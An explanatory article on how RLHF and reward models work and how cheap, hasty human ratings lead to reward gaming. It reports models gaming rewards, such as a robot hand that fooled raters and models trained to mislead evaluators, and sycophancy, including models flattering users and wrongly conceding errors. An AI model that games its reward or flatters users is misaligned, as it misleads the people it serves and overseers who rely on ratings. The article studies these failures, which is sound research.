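# Cheap human feedback and reward gaming in models trained on human ratings

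## What does it mean to train a model on human ratings?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge an AI model's outputs and developers adjust the model to produce more of what those people favour. Reinforcement learning in general improves a system by trial and reward. RLHF supplies a reward for tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write down a rule for it. Researchers first applied it mostly to control problems, such as moving simulated robots, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

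After pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, a language model has learned only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that Lambert was still revising in November 2026, gives an example. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some remarks about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and other later training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Developers get a model part of the way to answering like this by having it imitate good answers that people have written, and RLHF usually comes after that step.

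### From a choice to a score

A model trained on human ratings learns from people's choices between answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer.

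The chosen reply was also correct, since Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma in 2018. But the dataset records the choice without the reason. The user may have known who was president, or may simply have liked the fuller and more careful-sounding reply, and the training data would look the same either way.

Developers ask for comparisons because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Even so, nobody can afford to have a person judge every response that a model produces during training. So developers fit a reward model, which predicts what a rater would choose. They take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, the reward r. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired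 comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73% of the time; a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward is only meaningful when compared with another.

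Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to give the raters' choices the highest probability it can. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the rater's choice. Suppose the reward model at first scores the Zuma answer one point above the Ramaphosa answer, which the user chose. It then gives the user's choice a probability of 27%, and the penalty is 1.31. If an adjustment reverses the scores, the penalty falls to 0.31. After many thousands of such adjustments, the reward model gives high rewards to whatever features tended to accompany being chosen. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used 33,000 prompts at this stage, according to Lambert.

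Raters differ in expertise, attention and values, but the formula assumes that they all share one underlying scale of quality and that any disagreement is noise.

### From a score to a changed model

The model in training is called the policy, because one can see it as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. In the last stage the policy generates responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers do not let this run without limit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

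expected reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. For each response the policy now gives, developers calculate how many times more probable it is than it was at the start, then average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting model would seldom have given. The KL term penalises this movement for two reasons. The starting model has general abilities that developers do not want to lose, and the reward model is imperfect, with weak spots that a policy can exploit if it drifts too far.

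β is the optimisation strength. A larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so training pushes harder towards high reward. The best possible policy for this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Go back to South Africa, and suppose that the starting model gives only those two answers, with Zuma four times out of five. Suppose also that the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer one point higher. With β = 1 the best policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 40% of the time instead of 20%. With β = 3 it does so 83% of the time, and with β = 10 more than 99.9%. The reward model is the same in all three cases, and it predicts only that 73 raters in 100 would side with Ramaphosa. A hard enough push turns that majority into near-certainty, and it would do the same for a majority that was wrong.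 (Actual training algorithms only approximate this ideal policy.)

Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a reward model and leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. Developers draw N responses to a prompt, score them all and keep the one with the highest reward. N serves the same purpose here as β. In the same example, four draws include at least one Ramaphosa answer 59% of the time, and sixteen draws do so 97% of the time. Some developers instead use Direct Preference Optimization, which has no separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the raters' choices. It is derived from the same objective and the same Bradley-Terry formula, so the policy still learns whatever the raters favoured.

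The meaning of β varies between papers, so it helps to check where it appears in the formula. Many papers use β for the penalty itself. In Lambert's book, which does this, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, so his β = 0.1 is the β = 10 of the example above. Liu and colleagues write the penalty as τ, set β equal to τ when they derive Direct Preference Optimization, and later use β for the reliability of an individual rater.

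### Three rewards and two gaps

All of this rests on a premise that *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) spells out: if the reward used in training is a good proxy for the one that developers care about, then raising the first should also raise the second. To see how the premise can fail, it helps to separate three quantities, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, do. One of their experiments trained a model to write short programs, and there each of the three has a concrete form. (A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the output.)

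| | What it is | In the programming experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | What the developers want | The program passes every unit test, 34 on average |
| Human reward | What raters approve in practice | A student with ten minutes judges the program correct |
| Proxy reward | What the reward model or automatic grader scores | The program passes the two simplest unit tests |

The researchers used a proxy here instead of a reward model because they had too few human evaluations of programs to train one. In a pilot study, their raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers built the proxy to match.

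The human reward differs from the true reward because raters misjudge quality, and the proxy reward differs from the human reward because the reward model mispredicts raters. Wen and colleagues measured how closely these rewards correlated, with 1 being a perfect correlation. The proxy correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, and the raters correlated with one another at 0.63, so the proxy predicted a rater almost as well as a second rater would have. The true reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49. In this experiment, the gap between the raters and the truth was therefore larger than the gap between the proxy and the raters. The raters were ten students judging one kind of task, and the second gap could well be the larger one elsewhere.

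The remedy depends on whether the larger error is in the reward model's predictions of the raters or in the raters' own judgments. More ratings help a reward model predict raters, but they do not by themselves make the raters' judgments correct.

What developers want can be hard to define. A program either passes its tests or it does not, but many ratings concern offensiveness or tone. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgment might play. It might extend the designers' own judgment to cases they have no time for, in which case the designers may overrule it whenever they disagree. It might be evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or the raters might have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. If they have that authority, the gap between their ratings and the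 right answer narrows by definition, because a representative group's decision is part of what makes an answer right. Where a task has a factually correct answer, the gap exists under any interpretation that aims for factual accuracy. Most of the experiments on cheap feedback use such tasks because errors can be counted.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking, or reward gaming, is getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. It is closely related to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Human approval is one such measure. Before training selects for approval, it may be a fair sign that a response is correct. Training then favours correct responses, but also incorrect ones that win approval for other reasons, so approval becomes a less reliable sign of correctness.

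Some hacks raise the proxy score in ways that anyone who looked at the output would notice. Wen and colleagues cite a summarisation model from 2017 that its developers rewarded for high ROUGE scores, an automatic count of the words that a summary shares with a reference text. The model's summaries scored well but were barely readable.

A model can also satisfy raters without doing the task. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping. The raters could not tell the difference because they saw only flat images of the scene. Training strengthened this movement because people approved it, which requires no intention to deceive.

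Wen and colleagues argue that a hack that gets past only the proxy does less harm, because people who recognise a bad output can reject it. Training also finds such a hack more easily, because proxies are often crude and training optimises the proxy directly, while raters' judgment affects training only through the proxy. An output that also fools people has to exploit a weakness that the proxy and the raters share. This is a demanding condition, but shared weaknesses are to be expected because a reward model learns from raters' choices.

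This makes reward hacking harder to test for. The natural way to check a trained model is to show its outputs to people and see whether they still approve. That check would have caught the unreadable summaries but missed the robotic hand, unless the new raters had a better view than the old ones.

### Human ratings in 2026

Human ratings are no longer the only source of reward, and in many training runs they are not the main one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two other sources. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that an AI grader applies to each response. Lambert calls RLHF "now just one piece of post-training", the work that follows pretraining, and says the main innovation is in verifiable rewards and the training of reasoning. Coyne still calls RLHF the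 dominant technique for the narrower job of fitting models to human goals and values.

Developers still collect human ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that workers on data platforms help improve the company's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and adds that chats that users rate with the thumbs buttons may be used for training. Anthropic does not separate that preference data into human and AI judgments. The leading developers do not publish their full training methods, so outsiders cannot calculate the human share.

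It is clearer which work goes to automatic checks, human raters and AI graders than how much each of them does. Automatic checks need an outcome that a computer can verify, and Liu and colleagues note that even then they measure only a narrow part of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety and tone. Human raters and AI graders judge those qualities, and both make errors of their own. As a result, people now do much of their rating on tasks where no automatic test can catch their mistakes.

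## Why are ratings often hasty, and what do hasty raters reward?

AI companies buy much of their rating through contractors and online platforms. Google's raters are among the best documented because some have complained in public. Many work for GlobalLogic, a services firm owned by Hitachi. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that GlobalLogic had long used "generalist raters" to moderate Google search, and that in 2023 it began work on Google's AI products with a group called "super raters".

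The reported pay is low. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* relays a Bloomberg report that contractors at two other firms earned as little as $14 an hour for reviewing answers from Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* gives three workers' own estimates of their hourly pay on the platform Outlier, counting unpaid hours: around $4 in Portugal, under $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany.

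Working slowly also costs raters money. Outlier's British job ads warn that lower rates may apply to onboarding and to "project overtime phases". Where a platform pays by the task, a rater who checks carefully earns less per hour than one who does not. Raters who object have little bargaining power. A task lead on a team of super raters told Fortune (2025) that workers who push for better conditions are "intimidated or fired", and Outlook Business, citing WIRED, reports that over 200 contract workers were dismissed from the Google project in about two months.

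In accounts that the Guardian and WIRED published in 2025, GlobalLogic's raters described a timer that went from 30 minutes a task to 15, and later limits of about five minutes. Suppose a task consists of two 500-word answers, each with ten claims that the rater could look up. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading both answers takes about four minutes. The remaining time allows over a minute to check each claim under the 30-minute limit, about half a minute under the 15-minute limit, and two or three seconds under the five-minute limit.

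These accounts do not show how the ratings affected a model. Android Authority reports that when TechCrunch asked Google about its raters, Google replied that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that in aggregate they help measure how well its systems work. That may well be true, but Google presumably also uses those measurements when it decides what to change.

The cheapest feedback comes from users, who rate answers for free. A thumbs-up takes a second, and nobody checks whether the user read the whole answer. Users know what they wanted, which a contractor has to guess. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily judge whether the reply is correct. Developers still use these ratings. OpenAI had added them to the reward for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 because the model flattered people.

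### Settling for good enough

Survey researchers call the natural response to such conditions satisficing, which means settling for a good enough answer instead of working out the best one. Herbert Simon coined the word for decisions in general, and the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied it to questionnaires in 1991. A careful respondent has to interpret the question, search their memory, form a judgment and fit it to the available options. A satisficer rushes or skips some of these steps. Krosnick expected more satisficing when a question is hard and the respondent has little ability or motivation to answer it well. All three conditions hold when a rater is paid per comparison to judge two long answers on an unfamiliar subject.

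Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) argue in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that annotators look for shortcuts, so they rely on surface properties such as fluency instead of properties that take effort to check, such as factual accuracy. The resulting heuristic rating judges something easy to see but is recorded in the data as a judgment of quality.

### Length and polish

Length is the easiest thing to see. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) notes that human evaluators in a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues thought longer summaries were better. The AI judges in the paper's own experiment behaved in much the same way. Four of them compared summaries of 200 articles and chose the longer one in about 74% of the pairs they decided, although the winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than the losers. Hosking and colleagues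 found that human raters' scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive.

None of this proves that raters reward length itself, since longer answers often contain more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews research on both sides. A 2023 study found that ordinary reward models can learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text does not help. A 2024 study of AI judges separated the part of an answer's appeal that depends on length from the part that does not, and argued that long answers win mainly because they carry more information. To settle the question for human raters, researchers would have to pad answers without adding information and see whether the ratings still rose. It is similarly hard to tell whether raters reward headings and bullet points for their own sake, because long answers tend to have more of them and they sometimes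 make an answer easier to use.

Fluency used to help raters tell good answers from bad ones, because weak models wrote bad sentences, but by 2023 it no longer did. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to mark 900 outputs, mostly from language models, for ten kinds of error, and a separate group to give the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. Grammar and spelling errors appeared in fewer than 1% of the outputs, too few to influence the scores. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the request lowered it much less, so a model could score well overall despite important mistakes.

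### Confidence

Hosking and colleagues then varied the tone on purpose. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under instructions that the raters could not see. One instruction asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer, as if the model knew the subject well. Another asked for a cautious and uncertain one. Two more asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline set had no such instruction. Crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 for each type of error to estimate the true rate. The figures for factual errors, leaving out answers that refused the request, were these:

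| Tone of the answer | Share that crowdworkers marked as wrong | Share that the researchers marked as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, and the crowdworkers noticed the fewest in them. The cautious answers were more accurate partly because they were shorter and claimed less. The researchers' column is weaker evidence than the crowdworkers' because it covers only 300 answers, about 60 per instruction, and the people checking them knew what the experiment was about. The crowdworkers' column undercounts the errors that individual raters spotted, because the researchers kept only the most common verdict on each output, so an error that only one rater noticed was usually lost. Neither problem explains why crowdworkers marked a third as many errors when the tone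 changed from cautious to authoritative.

The raters seem to have been paying attention. In the first experiment, the researchers planted answers that belonged to a different prompt, and the raters marked these down more than 97% of the time. The way they were paid may be a better explanation. Raters received £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and their median earnings were just over £13 an hour. That works out at about 22 pairs an hour, or less than three minutes a pair. In that time they had to read a prompt and two answers, look for several kinds of error and check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Taking longer would have lowered their hourly wage.

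Raters also marked the planted answers as less factually accurate, although an answer to the wrong question can still be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and then let it influence their score on each criterion. If so, all the scores on a detailed form may reflect that one impression.

Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, which does not show which causes which, since a good answer may also strike people as assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human ratings, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that such training raises assertiveness more than quality. The evidence is at most suggestive, because the models differed in many other ways.

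### Agreement

Models could learn sycophancy from ratings if raters like answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held equal.

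The statistical model predicted 71.3% of the choices in unseen pairs using these features alone, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effect was small, since no feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred by more than about 6%. Being truthful also made an answer more likely to be preferred. In a more direct test, people tended, though not reliably, to prefer a truthful correction to a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake.

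The assistants of the time behaved as if agreeing with users was rewarded. When a user told Claude 1.3 "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. We can't tell from the preference data whether the ratings caused this.

Agreement is not always a fault, since a good answer agrees when the user says something true. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore graded the user's claims as well as the answers. They used the same Anthropic data, known as HH-RLHF, along with votes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare two chatbots, and Community Alignment, a dataset of ratings from five countries built to study how raters' values differ. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable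 one.

| Dataset | All claims | True factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too strong to say that raters like agreement and so teach models to flatter. In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement is a preference for answers that were right to agree. In Chatbot Arena, however, users favoured agreement most when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. These findings depend on an AI grader's judgments of the claims and answers, although the grader matched the majority human label in 92% of the cases the team checked. Unlike Sharma and colleagues, the team also did not control for other features of the answers, so length or tone may explain some of the preference for agreement.

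The best experimental evidence also concerns personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do. On general advice questions, human answers endorsed the user 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 points higher, if the article's "48%" means percentage points, as its charts suggest. The team also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these.

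The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either backed them or took the community's side. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model set to be either agreeable or critical. People rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were 13% more likely to say they would come back to it.

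The same replies made people handle the conflict worse, at least by most people's standards. After agreeable replies, participants were surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, 50% of those given agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those given critical ones. Some described the agreeable model as "objective" or "honest", so they may not have realised that they were rewarding agreement.

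Friendliness does not seem to explain the higher ratings. Cheng and colleagues varied the style of the replies separately, and a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on rated quality. Telling people that a human had written the reply did raise its rating, although the text was identical. The study's main weakness is that it compared agreement only with open disapproval, with no neutral condition. The team found that people often took "neutral" replies for agreement. A tactful reply that partly disagreed might have been rated higher than the critical one.

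### When a shortcut is reasonable

Raters are sometimes right to use shortcuts, because a visible feature such as length can predict quality better than a hurried check does. Suppose the longer of two answers is better in 70% of pairs, and a rater with one minute to check picks the better one only 60% of the time. That rater would make fewer mistakes by always choosing the longer answer.

Some of the features above pass this test better than others. Length may pass if longer answers really do contain more information. Complex language passed weakly in an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, who found factual errors in 18.6% of the complex answers and 25.0% of the simple ones. Agreement is a useful sign only when the rater knows the subject.

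Assertiveness failed as a guide to accuracy, partly because the experimenters had instructed the model to sound assertive. Among people, a confident tone carries some information, because someone who sounds sure and turns out to be wrong loses reputation. Instructing a model to sound sure doesn't make it better informed. Training on ratings can also make tone uninformative, by making every answer sound confident whether or not the model is likely to be right. A shortcut that was sensible when the raters started can therefore stop being sensible, even if the raters don't change.

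### Ratings with no preference behind them

The shortcuts described so far all involve a preference, even if it is for the wrong thing, but some ratings may not express a preference at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave unrelated answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The respondent has no opinion but gives an answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

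Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, the dataset that includes the question about South Africa's president. One rater saw the greeting "Hello" with the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, because the content gave nobody a reason to prefer anything, and another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, and the answer might look balanced or evasive depending on the rater's mood.

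The 44 cases cannot show how common this is, since the team selected them for being inconsistent. A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea. It contains people's ratings of how harmful requests are, and Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of requests in it that mean the same thing in different words. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of these comparisons. In the most extreme case, somebody gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that asked for much the same thing in different technical terms.

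Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted it. Screening out a few careless people would therefore not remove it. The researchers accept that many ratings express stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. Asking people to explain their choices is also an unreliable test, because people sometimes defend a choice they never made, an effect known as choice blindness.

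### Four causes of a bad rating

Ratings can go wrong for different reasons, which call for quite different remedies. When raters are timed or paid by the piece, a likely reason is too little effort. They could have found the error but did not look hard enough, and more time or better pay should help. Attention checks catch only the worst cases. Raters in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues passed them easily and still missed most of the factual errors.

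More time does little to help a rater who lacks the necessary knowledge. Someone who can't follow a mathematical proof may spend an hour on it and still have to judge it by how it looks. The developer then needs to find a different rater or help this one. In practice, a lack of effort is easy to confuse with a lack of knowledge. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues had ten minutes each, and we can't tell from their verdicts alone whether they needed more time or more skill.

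A diligent, expert rater can also lack the information needed to judge well. The people who approved of the robotic hand in the example from Casper and colleagues would have needed a second camera angle. Information is also missing when users rate advice about personal conflicts, because both the model and the user rely on the user's side of the story. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so the replies that people rated higher also gave them less information for judging the advice.

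Finally, the rater may really prefer the pleasing answer. The participants who discussed their own conflicts knew more about them than any expert could and had a whole conversation to form an opinion, yet they still preferred the model that took their side. More careful rating of this kind might only record that preference more accurately. Whether the preference counts as an error depends on what the developer wanted from the rating, which is the point of Coyne's distinction between raters as evidence and raters as people with a right to decide. A developer who wants the model to give good advice has to ask something other than which reply people liked, or ask someone other than the person being flattered. The differences between the three datasets of Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this choice could matter a good deal, although the datasets differ in prompts and models as well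 as raters.

Researchers can tell the causes apart by taking a sample of ratings back to the same people and changing one thing at a time. They can give each rater another half hour, then an expert's explanation, then whatever information was missing, and note when the rating changes. If it never changes, and the rater gives the same rating a month later, it probably reflects what the rater really thinks.

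## Do rating errors cancel out when many are collected?

Random errors largely cancel, because each is as likely to favour one answer as the other, but collecting more ratings only reinforces errors that most raters share. Hasty rating produces both kinds. For example, hurried raters may misread a question and pick either answer, or they may trust a confident tone and consistently pick the answer that has it.

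### Random errors

Suppose that a fraction p of raters would prefer answer A to answer B if they judged carefully, and that each choice then has a probability e of flipping, whatever the answers are. A recorded vote for A is either a vote for A that survived or a vote for B that flipped, so the recorded share is:

p' = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this formula to analyse training on noisy ratings. If 80% of careful raters prefer A and 20% of choices flip, then p' = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.68. Most ratings still favour A, as they would at any flip rate below one half.

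But the reward model learns a weaker preference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference share of p corresponds to a reward difference of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.39 for the careful raters' 80% share and 0.75 for the recorded 68%. Collecting more ratings will not restore the difference, because the recorded share stays at 68%. Errors reduce the reward difference most for the strongest preferences. If 99% of careful raters would reject a dangerous answer, the reward difference should be 4.60, but flipping 20% of choices reduces it to 1.35.

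Random errors also make ratings less informative. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved a limit on how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one. The limit grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2e), where e is the fraction of labels flipped, and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Keeping the same guarantee as with no flipped labels therefore takes 2.8 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%. The proof assumes a simplified type of policy and a training method that corrects for a known flip rate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The predicted trend still appeared, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that extra comparisons let the noise average out.

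Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, object that the flip rate is unlikely to be the same for every pair. For example, long answers take more effort to compare, so raters may misjudge them more often. The formula still holds if each pair has its own e, but e can exceed one half for some pairs. With p = 0.8 and e = 0.6, the recorded share for A is 44%, and the reward model learns to prefer B. An error rate that high is hard to explain by inattention, since a rater who tossed a coin would be wrong only half the time. Something about the pair must be leading raters to the wrong answer.

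### Shared errors

A developer can ask several people to compare each pair of responses and keep the majority's choice. The mathematical case for this goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet argued that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

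| Number of votes | Majority is right if each rater is right 70% of the time | Majority is right if each rater is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

With three raters who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34% of cases and exactly two in another 44%, which add up to the 78%. The right-hand column describes items that look right but are wrong, such as a program that works on simple inputs and fails on unusual ones. Hosking and colleagues effectively took a majority vote when they kept the most common verdict on each answer, and the vote missed most of the factual errors in authoritative answers.

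The raters in the right-hand column do not copy one another and need not even meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting does not make votes statistically independent, because voters still share evidence, concepts and surroundings, such as the heat or noise in a room. In its more realistic theorem, voters are right more often than wrong overall but do badly on some questions. A larger group still helps, but its accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which the evidence favors the right answer, plus half the share on which it favors neither answer. If one pair in ten misleads most raters and the rest do not, even a very large panel will be right only 90% of the time.

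### Agreement is a poor test of quality

Agreement between raters is a common check on ratings. It helps detect random errors, but it can make shared errors look like the best data in the set. Suppose a developer keeps only the pairs on which three raters agree. On ordinary pairs, where each rater is right 70% of the time, all three agree 37% of the time. On misleading pairs, where each rater is right only 10% of the time, all three agree 73% of the time, almost always on the wrong answer. The developer would keep the misleading pairs about twice as often as the ordinary ones.

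Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = votes / (1 + (votes − 1) × average correlation)

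For the nine judges, the result is 2.2, and at this correlation adding more judges could not raise it above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes hardly helped.

People did better on the same formula. Kohli estimates that ten human labels carried as much information as four to six independent ones. But these tests defined the right answer as the one most of 100 human annotators chose. An error that most annotators made therefore counted as correct, so the estimate leaves out the errors that a majority vote cannot remove.

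### Experiments with swapped ratings

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when their choices are reversed, and how many reversed choices a reward model can tolerate. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. Half of the comparisons were followed by a page that showed the answer they had supposedly picked and asked them to justify it. For each person, four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected reply, which said that Lucifer was a planet, this person praised its "specific and accurate information".

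The 91% suggests that asking raters to explain their recorded choices would catch few recording errors. The rate could differ in ordinary rating work, where people often see both answers throughout and give no reasons. The participants may still have had real preferences. In about a third of the swaps, the reason they gave fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered what they liked about it. In 21% the reason fitted the swapped answer, and in most of the rest it was too vague to match to either. The result also doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, because the answers were swapped after the participants had chosen.

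Wu then gave fifteen AI judges a similar test. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices, and the experimenter replied as if the model had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted the mistake at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some models relied on their written explanations to notice the mistake. When DeepSeek-R1 gave only its choice, without an explanation, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still noticed nearly every time.

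Most of the judge models changed their choice when the experimenter described it correctly but disagreed and asked them to reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable data, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may switch less often. If they don't, a hint in the instructions about the preferred answer could push a whole panel toward that answer, and a majority vote would not remove the error.

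Wu trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset after swapping a random share of its 160,800 training labels. On pairs held back from training, Wu measured the reward margin (the average difference in reward between the chosen and rejected answers) and the accuracy (how often the chosen answer got the higher reward).

The smaller model's margin fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were flipped, and the larger model's when 32.6% were. Accuracy fell much less. The smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and 4.5 points with 30% flipped, and it fell to chance only at 50%. Wu rightly warns that a developer who watches only accuracy would miss the damage. Still, the pattern is roughly what the flipped-label formula predicts, since random flips shrink reward differences and mostly preserve their order.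 For a pair on which 80% of raters agree, the formula predicts that the margin halves when 22% of labels are flipped, which is between the results for the two models.

Swaps that followed a pattern did more harm than random ones. Wu reversed either the 30% of pairs with the largest difference in reward or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, while reversing the close ones nearly destroyed it. After the close pairs were reversed, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after the clear pairs were reversed and 20% after 30% of pairs were swapped at random. With random swaps, correct labels on similar pairs outnumber the wrong ones. Reversing every close pair removes those correct labels where the reward model depends on them most. Hurried raters may also rely most on length or tone when two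 answers are close in quality, though the experiment did not test this.

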